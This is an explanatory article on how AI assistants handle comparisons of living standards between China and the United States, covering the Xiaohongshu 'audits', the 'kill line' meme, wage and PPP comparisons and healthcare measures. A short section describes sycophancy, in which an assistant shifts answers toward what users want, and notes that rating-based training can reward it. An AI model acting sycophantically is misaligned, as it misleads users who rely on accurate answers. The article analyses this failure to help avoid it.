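# How AI assistants should answer questions about living conditions in rival countries

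## Why are questions about a rival country's living conditions hard to answer?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek how life in their own country compares with life in another, such as whether wages buy more there or how long a sick person waits for a doctor. When the two countries are political rivals, many people have picked a side before they ask. Governments and their critics both treat living standards as evidence about which political system is better, so a figure for rent or life expectancy becomes an argument for one side.

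Most research on the subject concerns China and the United States. Two recent social media episodes suggest what people in each country want to know about the other and how quickly the comparison goes wrong.

### Receipts on Xiaohongshu

In January 2025, with a US ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok about to take effect, many American users turned to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle app that English speakers call RedNote. It gained nearly 3 million US users on 13 January, according to the Similarweb traffic data in DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025). According to the writer Lavender Au in *‘Are you like us?’*, the app then added a translation function, and users began posting prices from their home cities, with receipts. One American, who had just worked six days in a row in manufacturing, asked whether this also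 happened in China.

Users compared salaries, rents and medical bills in such detail that people began to call the comparisons "audits". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN welcomed them in *Life 'audits' on Xiaohongshu demolish cross-cultural stereotypes* (2025), which quotes an American with a bill of more than $500 for a routine check-up and a Chinese user who said they could buy a decent flat at home for the price of a San Francisco parking space. Some Americans concluded that they had been living badly without knowing it. The Daily Dot reported on one who cried on camera after coming to believe that many Chinese people work less than 40 hours a week and own their homes.

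A Chinese blogger, whose post China Digital Times translated, looked at the same exchange and reached the opposite verdict, arguing that American bills are high because wages are high. A Chinese teacher on 5,000 yuan a month who works eight hours a day, six days a week, earns about 26 yuan an hour, or $3.50; the blogger put the American average at $24.60. The blogger gave no sources for these figures, and converting yuan into dollars ignores that many things cost less in China. Even so, people can compare the two countries honestly and still disagree, because China comes out ahead on bills and the United States on hourly pay. VOA's *Americans, Chinese compare cost of living on Xiaohongshu platform* cites analysts who made a milder version of the point, warning that such comparisons may not match more rigorous economic data.

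### The "kill line"

The other episode began in China. In video games, a "kill line" (斩杀线) is the level of health below which one more hit kills a character. In November 2025, a user of the video site Bilibili known as Squid King, who claims to be a student in Seattle, posted a five-hour video about American poverty that applied the phrase to real life. According to the video, Americans above the line get by, but one illness or lost job puts those below it on the street for good.

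In the New York Times article *Why China is suddenly obsessed with American poverty*, Li Yuan traces how the phrase "kill line" then spread to state and Communist Party media. In late December, state-run newspapers promoted it on Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter. The nationalist news site Guancha published more than a dozen commentaries in under two weeks, and in early January the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, Qiushi, used the phrase to describe American capitalism. By March, hashtags about it had drawn more than 600 million views on Weibo, according to the Taipei Times (2026). At Davos, a Chinese state-media journalist had asked the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the kill line several times, and Bessent said he did not understand the question.

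The meme draws on both accurate and unreliable material. Homelessness in the United States reached a record in 2024, at more than 771,000 people, 18 per cent up on the year before. But a state-run account also shared a video of a homeless man who had supposedly earned $450,000 a year in America, and the clip came from an old film about the streets of London. Squid King's stories include a part-time job collecting the corpses of ruined professionals. *Between Chinamaxxing and the Kill Line*, published in Jacobin, a socialist magazine with little reason to flatter American capitalism, calls this account "entirely unsubstantiated". The title also refers to the opposite fashion, "Chinamaxxing", in which young Americans take up Chinese habits such as drinking hot water and influencers imagine China as a frictionless utopia.

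Commentators then began applying the phrase to China. Some used it for Hebei province, where local policy had sharply raised winter fuel costs for rural households. Others wrote of a "35-year-old kill line", the age at which Chinese employers stop hiring and promoting people, according to StratNews Global's *From America to Home*. In January 2026 the death of Gao Guanghui, a 32-year-old programmer in Guangzhou, prompted more discussion. Gao had worked late on a Friday, got up the next morning to finish an urgent task, and collapsed at home. A colleague sent him a new task while he was in intensive care. The SAIS Observer's *The Concept of “斩杀线” (zhǎn shā xiàn)* reports that commenters compared the two countries, saying that Americans fall to the cost of living and Chinese office workers to overwork and competition.

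Censors were less tolerant of this use. They removed an essay by the legal blogger Li Yuchen, who had argued that the phrase let readers condemn a distant system and avoid awkward questions about their own lives. On 14 January Weibo restricted several of the discussions, and posts that drew parallels between the two countries began to disappear. The American version stayed in circulation, and in July 2026 中华网's *洋抖上一个名叫Katie的网友，分享了自己濒临斩杀线的现状* (2026) presented a TikTok user named Katie as close to the kill line, with 20 dollars left and no petrol to get to work.

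### Three claims in one sentence

The basic kill-line argument is that one misfortune can put an American on the street, that this cannot happen in China, and that life is therefore better in China. Each step needs a different kind of answer.

The first step is a factual claim about one country. Researchers can check this claim by counting homeless Americans and asking what happened to them before they lost their homes, although the count will have errors and "homeless" needs a definition.

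The middle step is a comparison, and its answer depends on the measure. Chinese statistics classify people by *hukou*, the household registration that usually follows place of birth, rather than by where they live, so migrant workers who move between crowded dormitories on the edge of a big city are not counted as homeless. City authorities also keep begging and rough sleeping out of view. China looks far better on a count of people visibly living on the street, but the gap probably narrows if the count includes everyone without a secure and decent place to live, though nobody can say by how much. Comparisons of the safety net also depend on what is measured. Ren Yi, a nationalist commentator quoted in the Taipei Times article, says that in China close and extended family will always help. Yuan points out that a serious illness can send a Chinese family into financial crisis, and that rural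 pensions often come to $20 or $30 a month.

Which country is better to live in is a judgement that depends on how much weight a person gives to security against ruin, income, free time, or being able to publish an essay like Li Yuchen's without having it removed the next day. Statistics can't determine those weights, so data alone can't establish that one country is better. But evidence can show that a reason for preferring one is mistaken. For example, someone might prefer China because they believe people there work less than 40 hours a week, which anyone can check and find to be false. Treating the whole question as a matter of opinion would leave that mistake uncorrected.

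### What people believe before they ask

A *geopolitical prior* is what a person believes about how countries compare before asking about them. Priors shape what people see. In a Hoover Institution essay, a critic of the Communist Party describes a taxi ride near Washington with a friend visiting from China. The driver mentioned that she had divorced, lost her job and moved to the area to start over. After getting out, the friend said excitedly, "That's a real-life kill line story." Yet the woman was working and planning her next step, which the kill line is supposed to rule out.

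*International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society*, by the political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015), provides the best evidence on how wrong such beliefs can be and what happens when someone corrects them. Huang gave Chinese participants a quiz about living conditions in rich countries, mostly the United States. It covered income, unemployment, life expectancy, schooling, inequality, home ownership, murder and deaths from pollution. Each question offered four figures. In the April 2014 version, the choices for annual personal income per head in the United States were $21,000, $44,000, $67,000 and $90,000, and the right answer was $44,000. Huang always placed the right answer second or third, so that participants' errors would show whether they thought too well or too badly of life abroad.

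In the experiments, randomly selected participants then learned which of their answers were wrong and what the correct figures were. Afterwards, all participants gave their opinions about China. Those who had overestimated foreign living conditions thought worse of China and its government than others did, and correcting them improved their view. Because the corrections were assigned at random, the improvement must come from the information and not from some other difference between participants who were corrected and those who weren't.

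Huang (2021), in *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”*, returned to the 2012 experiment and combined three ratings: satisfaction with China's present situation, optimism about its future, and how appropriate its political system seemed. Correcting people who had overestimated foreign conditions raised their combined score by about nine percentage points, to roughly the level of people whose estimates had been balanced from the start. Underestimating foreign conditions made no clear difference, and neither did correcting it. Huang's explanation, in UC Merced's *Study* (2015), a university summary of the research, is that even people who underestimate foreign countries still know that China lags behind. Knowledge of foreign leaders' names and foreign political events was mostly not significantly related to how people rated China.

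The nine-point figure can't be generalised to the whole Chinese public. Participants were internet users, and in the April 2014 round 79 per cent of them were in their twenties and half had a four-year degree, compared with 11 per cent of Chinese internet users generally. They also answered the opinion questions straight after seeing the corrections. The data are old too; China has grown richer since, and the common error seems to have changed direction. In March 2020 Huang asked more than 2,000 people how the rest of the world sees China. In North America and Western Europe a median of 35 per cent held a positive view, and 83 per cent of respondents guessed too high. Seeing the correct figures lowered their evaluation of China by 5.6 points. That quiz was about reputation, not living conditions, so it does not show that Chinese people now underrate American wages. It does show that accurate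 information can lower people's opinion of a government as well as raise it, so neither result is a sign that an assistant is biased.

People outside China also hold mistaken beliefs, and corrections are not always so effective. *When Facts Fail* (Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,365 people in Germany. Respondents put the Chinese share of foreign direct investment in their country at 33 per cent, when the true figure is 1 per cent. Telling them the true figure only modestly improved their stated view of the economic benefits.

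### How an assistant can get it wrong

An AI assistant is a language model that developers train in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. To predict well, it has to learn a great deal about the world, so it absorbs statistics, news reports and encyclopedias along with kill-line posts and grocery receipts. It has no separate store of true statements. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, collecting ratings of the answers it produces, and adjusting it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters reward answers that tell them they are right, the model will learn to give such answers.

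An assistant can fail the user at either stage. The simplest way is to give a wrong figure, which may be out of date or invented. A wrong figure does more harm when the answer sounds certain. An assistant is well *calibrated* when how sure its answers sound matches how often they are right. An assistant that states a hundred figures with certainty and gets thirty wrong is badly calibrated, even if the other seventy are useful.

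A model's *national lean* is its measured tendency to speak better or worse of a country, whether or not the facts justify it. *National bias* is the part of the lean that the evidence does not justify. The distinction matters because countries differ. In the United Nations figures from Huang's 2014 quiz, the murder rate is about 1 per 100,000 people in China and 4.7 in the United States. A model that described China as safer from murder on those figures would lean towards China without being biased. A model that called the two countries equally safe from murder would be wrong, even if it seemed even-handed.

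Finally, an assistant can be *sycophantic*, shifting its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want at the cost of accuracy or independent judgement. This is hard to detect in a single conversation, because every figure in the answer may be correct and the answer may still mislead because of the figures the assistant left out. Agreement with the user isn't proof of sycophancy either, since users are sometimes right. Testing for it requires asking the same question on behalf of different people and comparing the answers.

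The question "Are ordinary people better off in China or in the United States?" is vague no matter who asks it. It could come from an admirer of China's system who has spent a week watching kill-line videos, an American who loathes that system and expects to hear about censorship and sweatshops, or a nurse deciding where to work. "Ordinary people" might mean office workers in Guangzhou or the roughly 600 million Chinese who, by Yuan's figures, live on about $1,700 a year. "Better off" might refer to what a family has today or to how far it has come since the grandparents' time, and China's case is much stronger on the second reading.

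The admirer, the hostile American and the nurse should all get the same facts and the same account of what those facts leave open. The nurse also needs to know what hospitals pay nurses, how long the shifts are, and whether her licence is valid there. Giving her this extra information isn't mirroring, because her circumstances change which facts are relevant. The other two have shared only their politics, which don't affect what a nurse earns or how many people sleep on the street.

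## How can wages and incomes in two countries be compared?

The Chinese blogger who compared hourly pay during the Xiaohongshu audits wrote that the average American earned about seven times as much as a Chinese teacher, but gave no sources. In official statistics for 2025, the American figure is between 1.8 and 10.5 times the Chinese one, depending on the choice of workers, kind of income and conversion rate. An assistant that quotes one of these ratios therefore has to say what it compares.

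### Whose pay?

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes two main averages for urban wages, one for private units and one for "non-private units", which include government agencies, public institutions and foreign-funded companies. Its *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025* gives a mean of 71,590 yuan for private units and 129,441 yuan for non-private ones. The bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives an average exchange rate for the year of 7.1429 yuan to the dollar, which makes the two wages about $10,000 and $18,100.

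The nearest equivalent for the United States is the mean pay of all full-time and part-time employees on private payrolls, which was $1,254 a week in September 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in ProgramBusiness' *Newly Released BLS Report Shows Real Earnings Flat In September 2025*. That comes to about $65,200 over 52 weeks, which is 3.6 times the Chinese non-private wage and 6.5 times the private one. Both Chinese figures come from the Chinese government, so two people could cite it correctly and still disagree about the ratio.

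Pay also differs widely between jobs, which the overall averages don't show. Hotel and catering staff in private units average 55,123 yuan, while software and information technology staff in non-private units average 248,752. The relevant category for a nurse considering a move is health and social services, where the mean is 146,266 yuan in non-private units and 75,631 in private ones, though both figures include doctors.

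Many Chinese workers appear in neither series. The wage survey covers only urban employers with at least five staff, and it leaves out self-employed people and freelancers. Of the 725 million people at work in China at the end of 2025, about 250 million worked in rural areas. The country also has 301 million migrant workers, who have rural registration but work outside farming, and 180 million of them work away from their home area. Migrant workers earned an average of 5,075 yuan a month in 2025, according to official survey results in the People's Government of Hunan Province's *Income of China's Migrant Workers Continues to Grow in 2025* (2026). That is 60,900 yuan for someone who works all twelve months, and the American mean is 7.6 times as high. Some migrants work for the private companies in the wage survey, so the groups overlap and simply combining their figures would not give an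 average for all Chinese workers.

A mean is also a poor guide to the typical worker's pay, because a few very high salaries pull it up. The median, which half of workers earn more than, avoids this problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) reports a median of $1,204 a week for full-time American employees in 2025, or about $62,600 a year. This median is close to the mean only because the mean includes part-time workers. The Chinese wage release gives no median, so a comparison of typical people has to use household income instead.

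### Hours, taxes and households

Chinese employees work longer hours for their pay than Americans do. Employees of Chinese enterprises averaged 48.6 hours a week in 2025, according to the bureau's *National Economy Pushed Forward with Innovation-led and High-quality Development* (2026), well above the 40 hours that some Americans on Xiaohongshu took to be the upper limit. American employees, including part-timers, averaged 34.2 hours.

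Dividing the private-unit wage by these hours gives about 28 yuan ($3.97) an hour, so the blogger's teacher on 26 yuan was not unusual. The American mean was $36.67 an hour, about one and a half times the blogger's figure. At market exchange rates, that is about nine times the Chinese private-unit wage, while the blogger put the ratio at seven. The calculation ignores holidays and assumes that employees of private companies work the same hours as those of enterprises in general.

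The wage figures for both countries are before deductions. The Chinese ones include income tax and the employee's own contributions to social insurance and the housing fund. Disposable income comes closer to what people can spend. The bureau's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025* reports that China's mean disposable income was 43,377 yuan per person in 2025 and the median was 36,231. These figures divide a family's income among everyone in it, including children and grandparents, and they cover farmers and the self-employed.

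American statisticians report income by household. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) gives a median of $87,460 before tax. *Household Income Set Record High in 2025* (Bannister 2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, cites the same release for an after-tax median of $76,060. Neither figure should be compared directly with the Chinese median of 36,231 yuan, which is per person. An average American household has about 2.5 members, so the after-tax median is roughly $30,400 per person, or 6.0 times the Chinese median. This conversion is rough because the median household may not be of average size.

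Comparing a mean with a median would distort the result too. The same American median is only 5.0 times the Chinese mean. Comparing the two means would give a higher ratio than comparing the two medians, because high earners raise the mean further above the median in the United States than in China.

The definitions still don't match exactly. Chinese disposable income includes income in kind, such as food that a farming family grows and eats, whereas money income in the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* excludes benefits in kind. Americans also save far less than people in China, where the average person spent 29,476 yuan of the 43,377 and saved almost a third. Comparing consumption would therefore put China further behind than comparing income does.

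Where a person lives in China matters more than any of these adjustments. The median is 51,115 yuan in urban areas and 20,711 in rural ones. The poorest fifth of the population averages 10,150 yuan and the richest fifth 103,778. Li Yuan's figure of $1,700 a year for the poorest 600 million resembles one that Premier Li Keqiang gave in 2020, when he said that 600 million people had a monthly income of around 1,000 yuan. By 2025 the poorest two-fifths, about 560 million people, averaged around 16,400 yuan a year, or $2,300. They are still poor, but Li Yuan's figure is now about a quarter too low.

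### What the money buys

All the ratios so far use the market exchange rate, which depends on trade and flows of capital. It says little about the price of a haircut in Chengdu. *Purchasing power parity* (PPP) is a conversion rate that equalises the cost of the same basket of goods in two currencies:

PPP rate = cost of the basket in yuan ÷ cost of the same basket in dollars

Income in PPP dollars = income in yuan ÷ PPP rate

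If a basket of goods costs 350 yuan in China and $100 in the United States, the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is 3.5 yuan per dollar. In recent World Bank data, the rate for China's whole economy is roughly 3.5, about half the market rate of 7.14, so Chinese prices are on average about half of American ones. At the PPP rate, the Chinese median income of 36,231 yuan buys what about $10,350 would buy in America, and the ratio of American to Chinese median income falls from 6.0 to 2.9.

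The following ratios use 2025 figures and a PPP rate of 3.5. Each shows how many times larger the American amount is.

| What is compared | China (yuan) | United States ($) | Ratio at market rate | Ratio at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly pay, urban non-private units | 129,441 | 65,200 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean yearly pay, urban private units | 71,590 | 65,200 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Mean yearly pay, migrant workers | 60,900 | 65,200 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
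| Mean hourly pay, urban private units | 28.3 | 36.67 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Median disposable income per person, all China | 36,231 | 30,400 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Same, urban China only | 51,115 | 30,400 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Same, rural China only | 20,711 | 30,400 | 10.5 | 5.1 |

The PPP column is fairer for questions about daily life, but it rests on an estimated conversion rate. A rate of 4 instead of 3.5 would raise the median ratio from 2.9 to 3.4. The estimate comes from the International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates. The program collects prices in each participating country for closely specified products, such as rice of a given type and package size. It also collects data on rents, the salaries of public employees, and the prices of medicines, machinery and construction. The latest round covered 176 economies in 2021, and statisticians update the results by comparing each country's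 inflation since then.

Even with perfect price data, the statisticians would have to decide which country's shopping basket to use. Food, tobacco and alcohol make up 29 per cent of Chinese consumer spending, a much larger share than in America. People tend to buy more of whatever is cheap where they live, so an American basket makes China look expensive and a Chinese basket makes it look cheap. The usual remedy is to calculate both results and take the square root of their product, which is called the Fisher index. This is a reasonable compromise, although it doesn't reflect what any actual family buys.

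Housing is harder to compare, because most Chinese families own their homes and pay no rent that a price collector could record. A flat in a Chinese tower and an American suburban house also differ in size, age, heating and distance from work. In several rounds, the programme's Asian branch lacked usable rent data and assumed that countries' housing consumption differed in the same proportion as the rest of their consumption. For medical care, a patient's bill often depends more on insurance than on the cost of treatment. Statisticians therefore often compare what hospitals pay their staff. This method makes care look cheap wherever nurses earn little, and it doesn't measure whether the treatment worked.

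These difficulties have led to large revisions. In 2007, when the first round with a full set of Chinese prices came out, the World Bank cut its PPP estimate of the Chinese economy by about 40 per cent. The cut reflected new price data, not a fall in Chinese incomes. The earlier estimate had relied on old and partial data, while the new prices came from 11 cities and their surroundings and probably overstated what rural people paid. The next round, for 2011, reversed part of the cut.

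### How far can the official figures be trusted?

China's National Bureau of Statistics has withheld embarrassing data. In August 2023 it stopped publishing the urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, which had reached a record 21.3 per cent in June. It resumed in January 2024 with a new definition that left out students, and reported a rate of 14.9 per cent for December. Leaving out students can be justified, but changing the definition after a record high made the trend impossible to follow.

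Local officials have also falsified figures. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that governments there had inflated their revenues for years. A note in the bureau's summary of 2025 says that it revised the previous year's investment data partly because of "statistical law enforcement", its term for action against false reporting.

The income survey is less exposed to this kind of pressure than investment data are. The bureau selects 160,000 households to keep accounts of what they earn and spend, and its own survey teams send the records directly to headquarters, bypassing local government. The survey can still miss income that families prefer not to report. The economist Wang Xiaolu estimated that hidden income came to about 9 trillion yuan in 2008, most of it going to the richest tenth of households. Hidden income distributed this way would raise the mean much more than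 the median, which is another reason to prefer the median.

American statistics have also had problems recently. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report that also cut the estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Trump said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. Such revisions are routine, because some employers answer late. Two months later the federal government shut down, and nobody carried out the October household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics printed dashes in place of fourth-quarter earnings and warned that its 2025 averages, which use eleven months, are not strictly comparable with other years. The Census Bureau's *Median Income of Asian and Hispanic Households Rose From 2023 to 2024* (2025) also cautions readers about a new method for estimating migration and possible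 bias from people who don't respond.

The American agencies described the gaps in their data, and outsiders can check the revisions, whereas Chinese researchers have few ways to check the statistics bureau's figures or criticise it in public. But suspicion alone is no basis for a different number. The true Chinese median would have to be nearly three times the published one for the typical person in China to match the typical American at PPP. None of the documented problems would cause an error close to that size, and local officials in China have usually had reason to exaggerate prosperity.

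### The attempt to measure Soviet living standards

American officials faced a harder version of the same problem during the Cold War. In 1981 the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published *Consumption in the USSR*, a study by the economists Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards that drew on the CIA's work. They matched Soviet goods and services with American ones, calculated a price ratio for each category, and used the ratios to convert both countries' consumption into a common currency.

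Comparisons of consumption can depend on which country's prices are used. In 1976, Soviet consumption per person was 42.8 per cent of the American level at dollar prices and 27.6 per cent at rouble prices. Cars and appliances were expensive compared with bread in the Soviet Union, so rouble prices gave more weight to goods that Americans had in abundance. Schroeder and Edwards combined the two figures in a Fisher index to get 34.4 per cent.

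Critics attacked that number mostly for being too high. Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, argued that the true figure was closer to a fifth. A Soviet coat might be counted as equal to an American one but fit badly and wear out sooner. Official prices also left out the hours people spent queuing, and a low price didn't help a family when the shop had nothing to sell. Soviet statisticians, however, claimed that the country's national income was about two-thirds of America's.

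As the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed in 1991, Western economists could see its shops, its flats and more of its data. Their revisions mostly lowered the estimates of Soviet living standards, though they never agreed on a single figure. Abram Bergson of Harvard, who had pioneered the measurement of Soviet output, put consumption per person in 1985 at less than 30 per cent of the American level. A panel led by the economist James Millar reviewed the CIA's record for Congress. It found the agency's estimates of Soviet growth broadly reasonable but thought its comparisons with the United States had made Soviet living standards look too high.

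The 1981 study was right that Soviet citizens lived far below the American standard, but its figure probably overstated how well they lived. The main error came from quality and shortages, which price lists don't record. This is less of a problem in comparisons with China today, because shops are full and markets set most prices. The problem remains where the state still rations or subsidises things, such as places in good city schools and beds in leading hospitals.

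### Which claims survive

Some claims hold in every row of the table. The typical American has a higher income than the typical Chinese person, even after adjusting for prices and excluding rural China. Americans also earn more per hour worked. An assistant can state these claims without hedging, whichever system the user admires. But they are about typical people, and some jobs are exceptions. At PPP, the average Chinese software worker in a non-private unit earns about $71,000, which is more than the average American employee earns, though American software workers also earn far more than the average American employee.

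The claims that Americans earn six times as much as Chinese people and that they earn twice as much rest on different measures, and either is misleading if the measure isn't named. Whether China is catching up also depends on the measure. Median disposable income in China rose by 4.4 per cent in 2025 while consumer prices stayed flat, and the American after-tax household median rose by 3.1 per cent after inflation, so China gained ground in percentage terms. But the gap in dollars grew, because the typical Chinese person gained about $440 at PPP and the typical American about $920.

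Newer figures also show faster percentage growth in China. The bureau's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in the First Half of 2026* reports that the Chinese median for that period was 4.7 per cent higher than a year before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that American weekly earnings rose by 1.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter, while prices rose by 3.5 per cent. But the Chinese figure measures disposable income and the American one measures full-time pay. The half-year Chinese median also leaves out food that families grow for themselves, so doubling it would not give a proper estimate for 2026.

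The data can't show whether the real gap between typical incomes is closer to two and a half times or three and a half. The answer depends on how the quality of homes, schools and hospitals for the price differs between the two countries, and on how much income households conceal. Wage data also can't show whether a Chinese employee who works 48.6 hours a week would give up some pay for a shorter week, or has any choice about the hours.

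## How can access to healthcare in two countries be compared?

"Access to healthcare" can mean having insurance, being able to reach a service, being able to afford it, getting it without a long wait, or recovering afterwards. Which country looks better can depend on which of these is measured. Americans are more likely than Chinese people to have no health insurance, even though the typical American has a much higher income. But Chinese patients pay a far larger share of medical costs themselves and die more often of illnesses that doctors can treat. Access can also vary by measure for a single person. For example, a farmer in Gansu may have insurance but live hours from a surgeon, while a waiter in Houston may be unable to afford treatment at a nearby hospital that is among the world's best.

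### What each measure counts

Insurance coverage is the easiest part of access to count. At the end of 2025, public schemes covered about 95 per cent of people in China, according to official data in Xinhua's *China's basic medical insurance covers 1.33 bln people* (2026). In the United States, 8.3 per cent of people had no insurance in 2025, according to *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), a release from the CDC, the federal public health agency. Insurance Business' *US uninsured rate holds at 7.9% for 2025* (2026) gives the Census Bureau's figure for the same year as 7.9 per cent. The CDC counts people who had no insurance on the day of the interview, while the Census Bureau counts those who had none all year.

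The share of Americans without health insurance may be rising. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) puts it at 8.8 per cent for February to June 2026, though the increase is within the survey's margin of error. Some federal subsidies for buying insurance have expired, and Fortune (2026) cites a forecast that about 5 million fewer people will enrol in the subsidised marketplaces this year.

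Insurance doesn't help if no clinic offers the treatment, so the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank publish a service coverage index, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines 14 indicators in four groups: care for mothers and children, infectious diseases, chronic diseases, and the capacity of the health system. According to the WHO definition in Our World in Data's *The Universal Health Coverage (UHC) Service Coverage Index* (2026), the final score is the geometric mean of the four group scores, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Good hospitals therefore can't fully make up for missing vaccinations in the index. For example, a country that scores 90 in three groups and 40 in the other gets 73, while an ordinary average would give 78.

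The two organisations revised the index in 2025, so old and new scores are not comparable. Under the old weights, HIV treatment produced more than 60 per cent of the worldwide change in the index between 2000 and 2021, according to the World Bank's *Tracking Universal Health Coverage with updated indicators in the World Development Indicators*. A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of people get the care they need.

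A companion measure counts households that medical bills push into hardship. *Out-of-pocket* spending is what patients pay for care themselves, not counting insurance premiums. Under the 2025 definition, a household is in hardship if:

Out-of-pocket spending > 40% × (household budget − cost of basic needs)

The older definition compared medical spending with a family's whole budget, usually with a limit of 10 per cent. Suppose a family has 45,000 yuan a year and its basic needs cost 40,000. A hospital bill of 3,000 yuan is less than 7 per cent of the budget but 60 per cent of the 5,000 yuan left after basic needs, so it counts only under the new definition. The latest estimates end in 2022 and cover 168 countries, according to Universal Health Coverage Day's *Most countries make progress towards universal health coverage, but major challenges remain*. They rely on household surveys from different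 years, and the allowance for basic needs is higher in richer countries, so the measure is better for following one country over time than for ranking two. The share of all health spending that patients pay out of pocket is a cruder measure but easier to find.

No standard measure of waiting times covers both the United States and China. American surveys usually count the days until a new patient's appointment. Chinese patients complain more about queues on the day of the visit, and speak of "three longs and one short" (三长一短): long waits to register, see the doctor and pay, then a short consultation. According to *China* (2026), a profile by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation, they can see a specialist at a leading hospital without a referral. This saves a step but crowds the best hospitals. In a 2017 survey of such hospitals, outpatients rated their care 4.4 out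 of 5 overall and gave waiting times the lowest rating.

The best measure of results is the Healthcare Access and Quality Index. Haakenstad, Yearwood and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing performance of the Healthcare Access and Quality Index*, calculated it for 204 countries and territories from 32 causes of death that timely, good care should prevent before the age of 75. For some causes, including cancers, they divided deaths by new cases, which shows how often patients die once they are ill. For most of the others they used death rates, after replacing each country's exposure to risks such as smoking and pollution with the world average. Otherwise a country of heavy smokers would seem to have bad doctors. They then converted each rate to a score:

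Score = 100 × (ln worst rate − ln country's rate) ÷ (ln worst rate − ln best rate)

If the worst rate is 200 deaths per 100,000 people and the best is 2, a country with 20 scores 50. Because the score uses the logarithm (ln) of the death rate, halving the rate adds the same number of points wherever a country starts. The index is the plain average of the 32 scores.

Life expectancy is the average age newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. It is better known than the index but measures healthcare less well, because shootings, overdoses, car crashes and diet also affect it.

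### Where the ranking flips

The American out-of-pocket share below comes from federal health accounts, and the service coverage scores are the last ones under the old method.

| Measure | China | United States | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with health insurance, 2025 | about 95% | 91.7% | China |
| Service coverage index, 2021 (old method) | 81 | 86 | United States |
| Out-of-pocket share of health spending | over a third | about 11% | United States |
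| Healthcare Access and Quality Index, 2019 | 70.2 | 80.6 | United States |
| Same, ages 65 to 74 | 65.3 | 78.5 | United States |
| Life expectancy, 2021 | 77.6 | 76.4 | China |
| Life expectancy, 2024 | 79.0 | 79.0 | level |

China is ahead of the United States on insurance coverage but well behind on the share of health spending that patients pay themselves, because its insurance pays a smaller part of the bill. That share exaggerates the difference in burden, though. Americans spend about $15,000 per person a year on health and pay 11 per cent of it out of pocket. That is roughly $1,650, or 5.4 per cent of the typical after-tax income of $30,400. China spends 6 per cent of its GDP on health, or about 6,000 yuan per person, and patients pay a third of it out of pocket. That is 2,000 yuan, or 5.5 per cent of the median income of 36,231 yuan. This rough calculation divides average spending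 by a typical income and leaves out premiums, which cost Americans much more. But it suggests that out-of-pocket costs take a similar share of income in both countries.

The ranking of two countries by life expectancy can change from one year to another. The Commonwealth Fund's figure of 77.6 for China matches the WHO estimate for 2021, when Covid had cut American life expectancy to 76.4. By 2024 the American figure had recovered to 79.0, and China's health ministry also reported 79.0. An assistant that compared the 77.6 with the newer American figure would find an American lead of more than a year, but only because the figures are from different years. The American figure is still low for such a rich country. *U.S. Health Care from a Global Perspective, 2026* (Gunja, Gumas and Williams, 2026) puts American life expectancy nearly three years below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly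 wealthy countries.

The American lead on treatable deaths is firmer, but it shrank from 37 points on the index in 1990 to 10 in 2019. The two countries' margins of error just overlap for people of working age but are far apart for those aged 65 to 74. This may be partly because almost all Americans over 65 have insurance. The scores stop before the pandemic, and the American score is low for such a wealthy country. Canada, for example, scored 90.7.

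### What national averages leave out

China's 95 per cent coverage figure combines two different kinds of insurance. About 389 million people belong to the scheme for urban employees and 942 million to the one for other residents, according to Caixin's *China Medical Insurance Revenue Outpaces Spending for First Time in Years* (2026). Employers pay between 7 and 10.5 per cent of wages into the employee scheme, and workers add 2 per cent. In Guangzhou, where employers pay 7 per cent, the scheme would receive about 6,400 yuan a year for someone on the average private-sector wage. The resident scheme had about 900 yuan per member in 2021, of which the government paid 580. Most Chinese people depend on the resident scheme, which generally covers a smaller share of medical bills because it has so much less money per member.

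Household registration makes the difference larger. The resident scheme is local, and migrants without a formal job have usually enrolled in their home area. It often reimburses them less for treatment in the city where they work, although a national system now settles many bills directly between provinces. People who stay in the countryside are charged less but have fewer trained doctors nearby, because medical staff prefer to work in cities. The Commonwealth Fund also describes a safety net that helped 80 million people pay premiums or medical bills in 2023. Rural coverage has grown greatly since 1998, when only 5 per cent of rural people had any insurance.

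In the United States, access to healthcare varies by state. Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, and some states have refused to extend it to more adults. In those states, 18.1 per cent of working-age adults had no insurance in 2025, twice the 9.0 per cent in states that did extend it, according to the CDC. *Variation in Health Care Access and Quality Among US States* reports that Minnesota scored 92.3 and Mississippi 81.5 in the 2016 edition of the quality index. That edition used a different scale, so these scores can't be compared with the 2019 scores for China.

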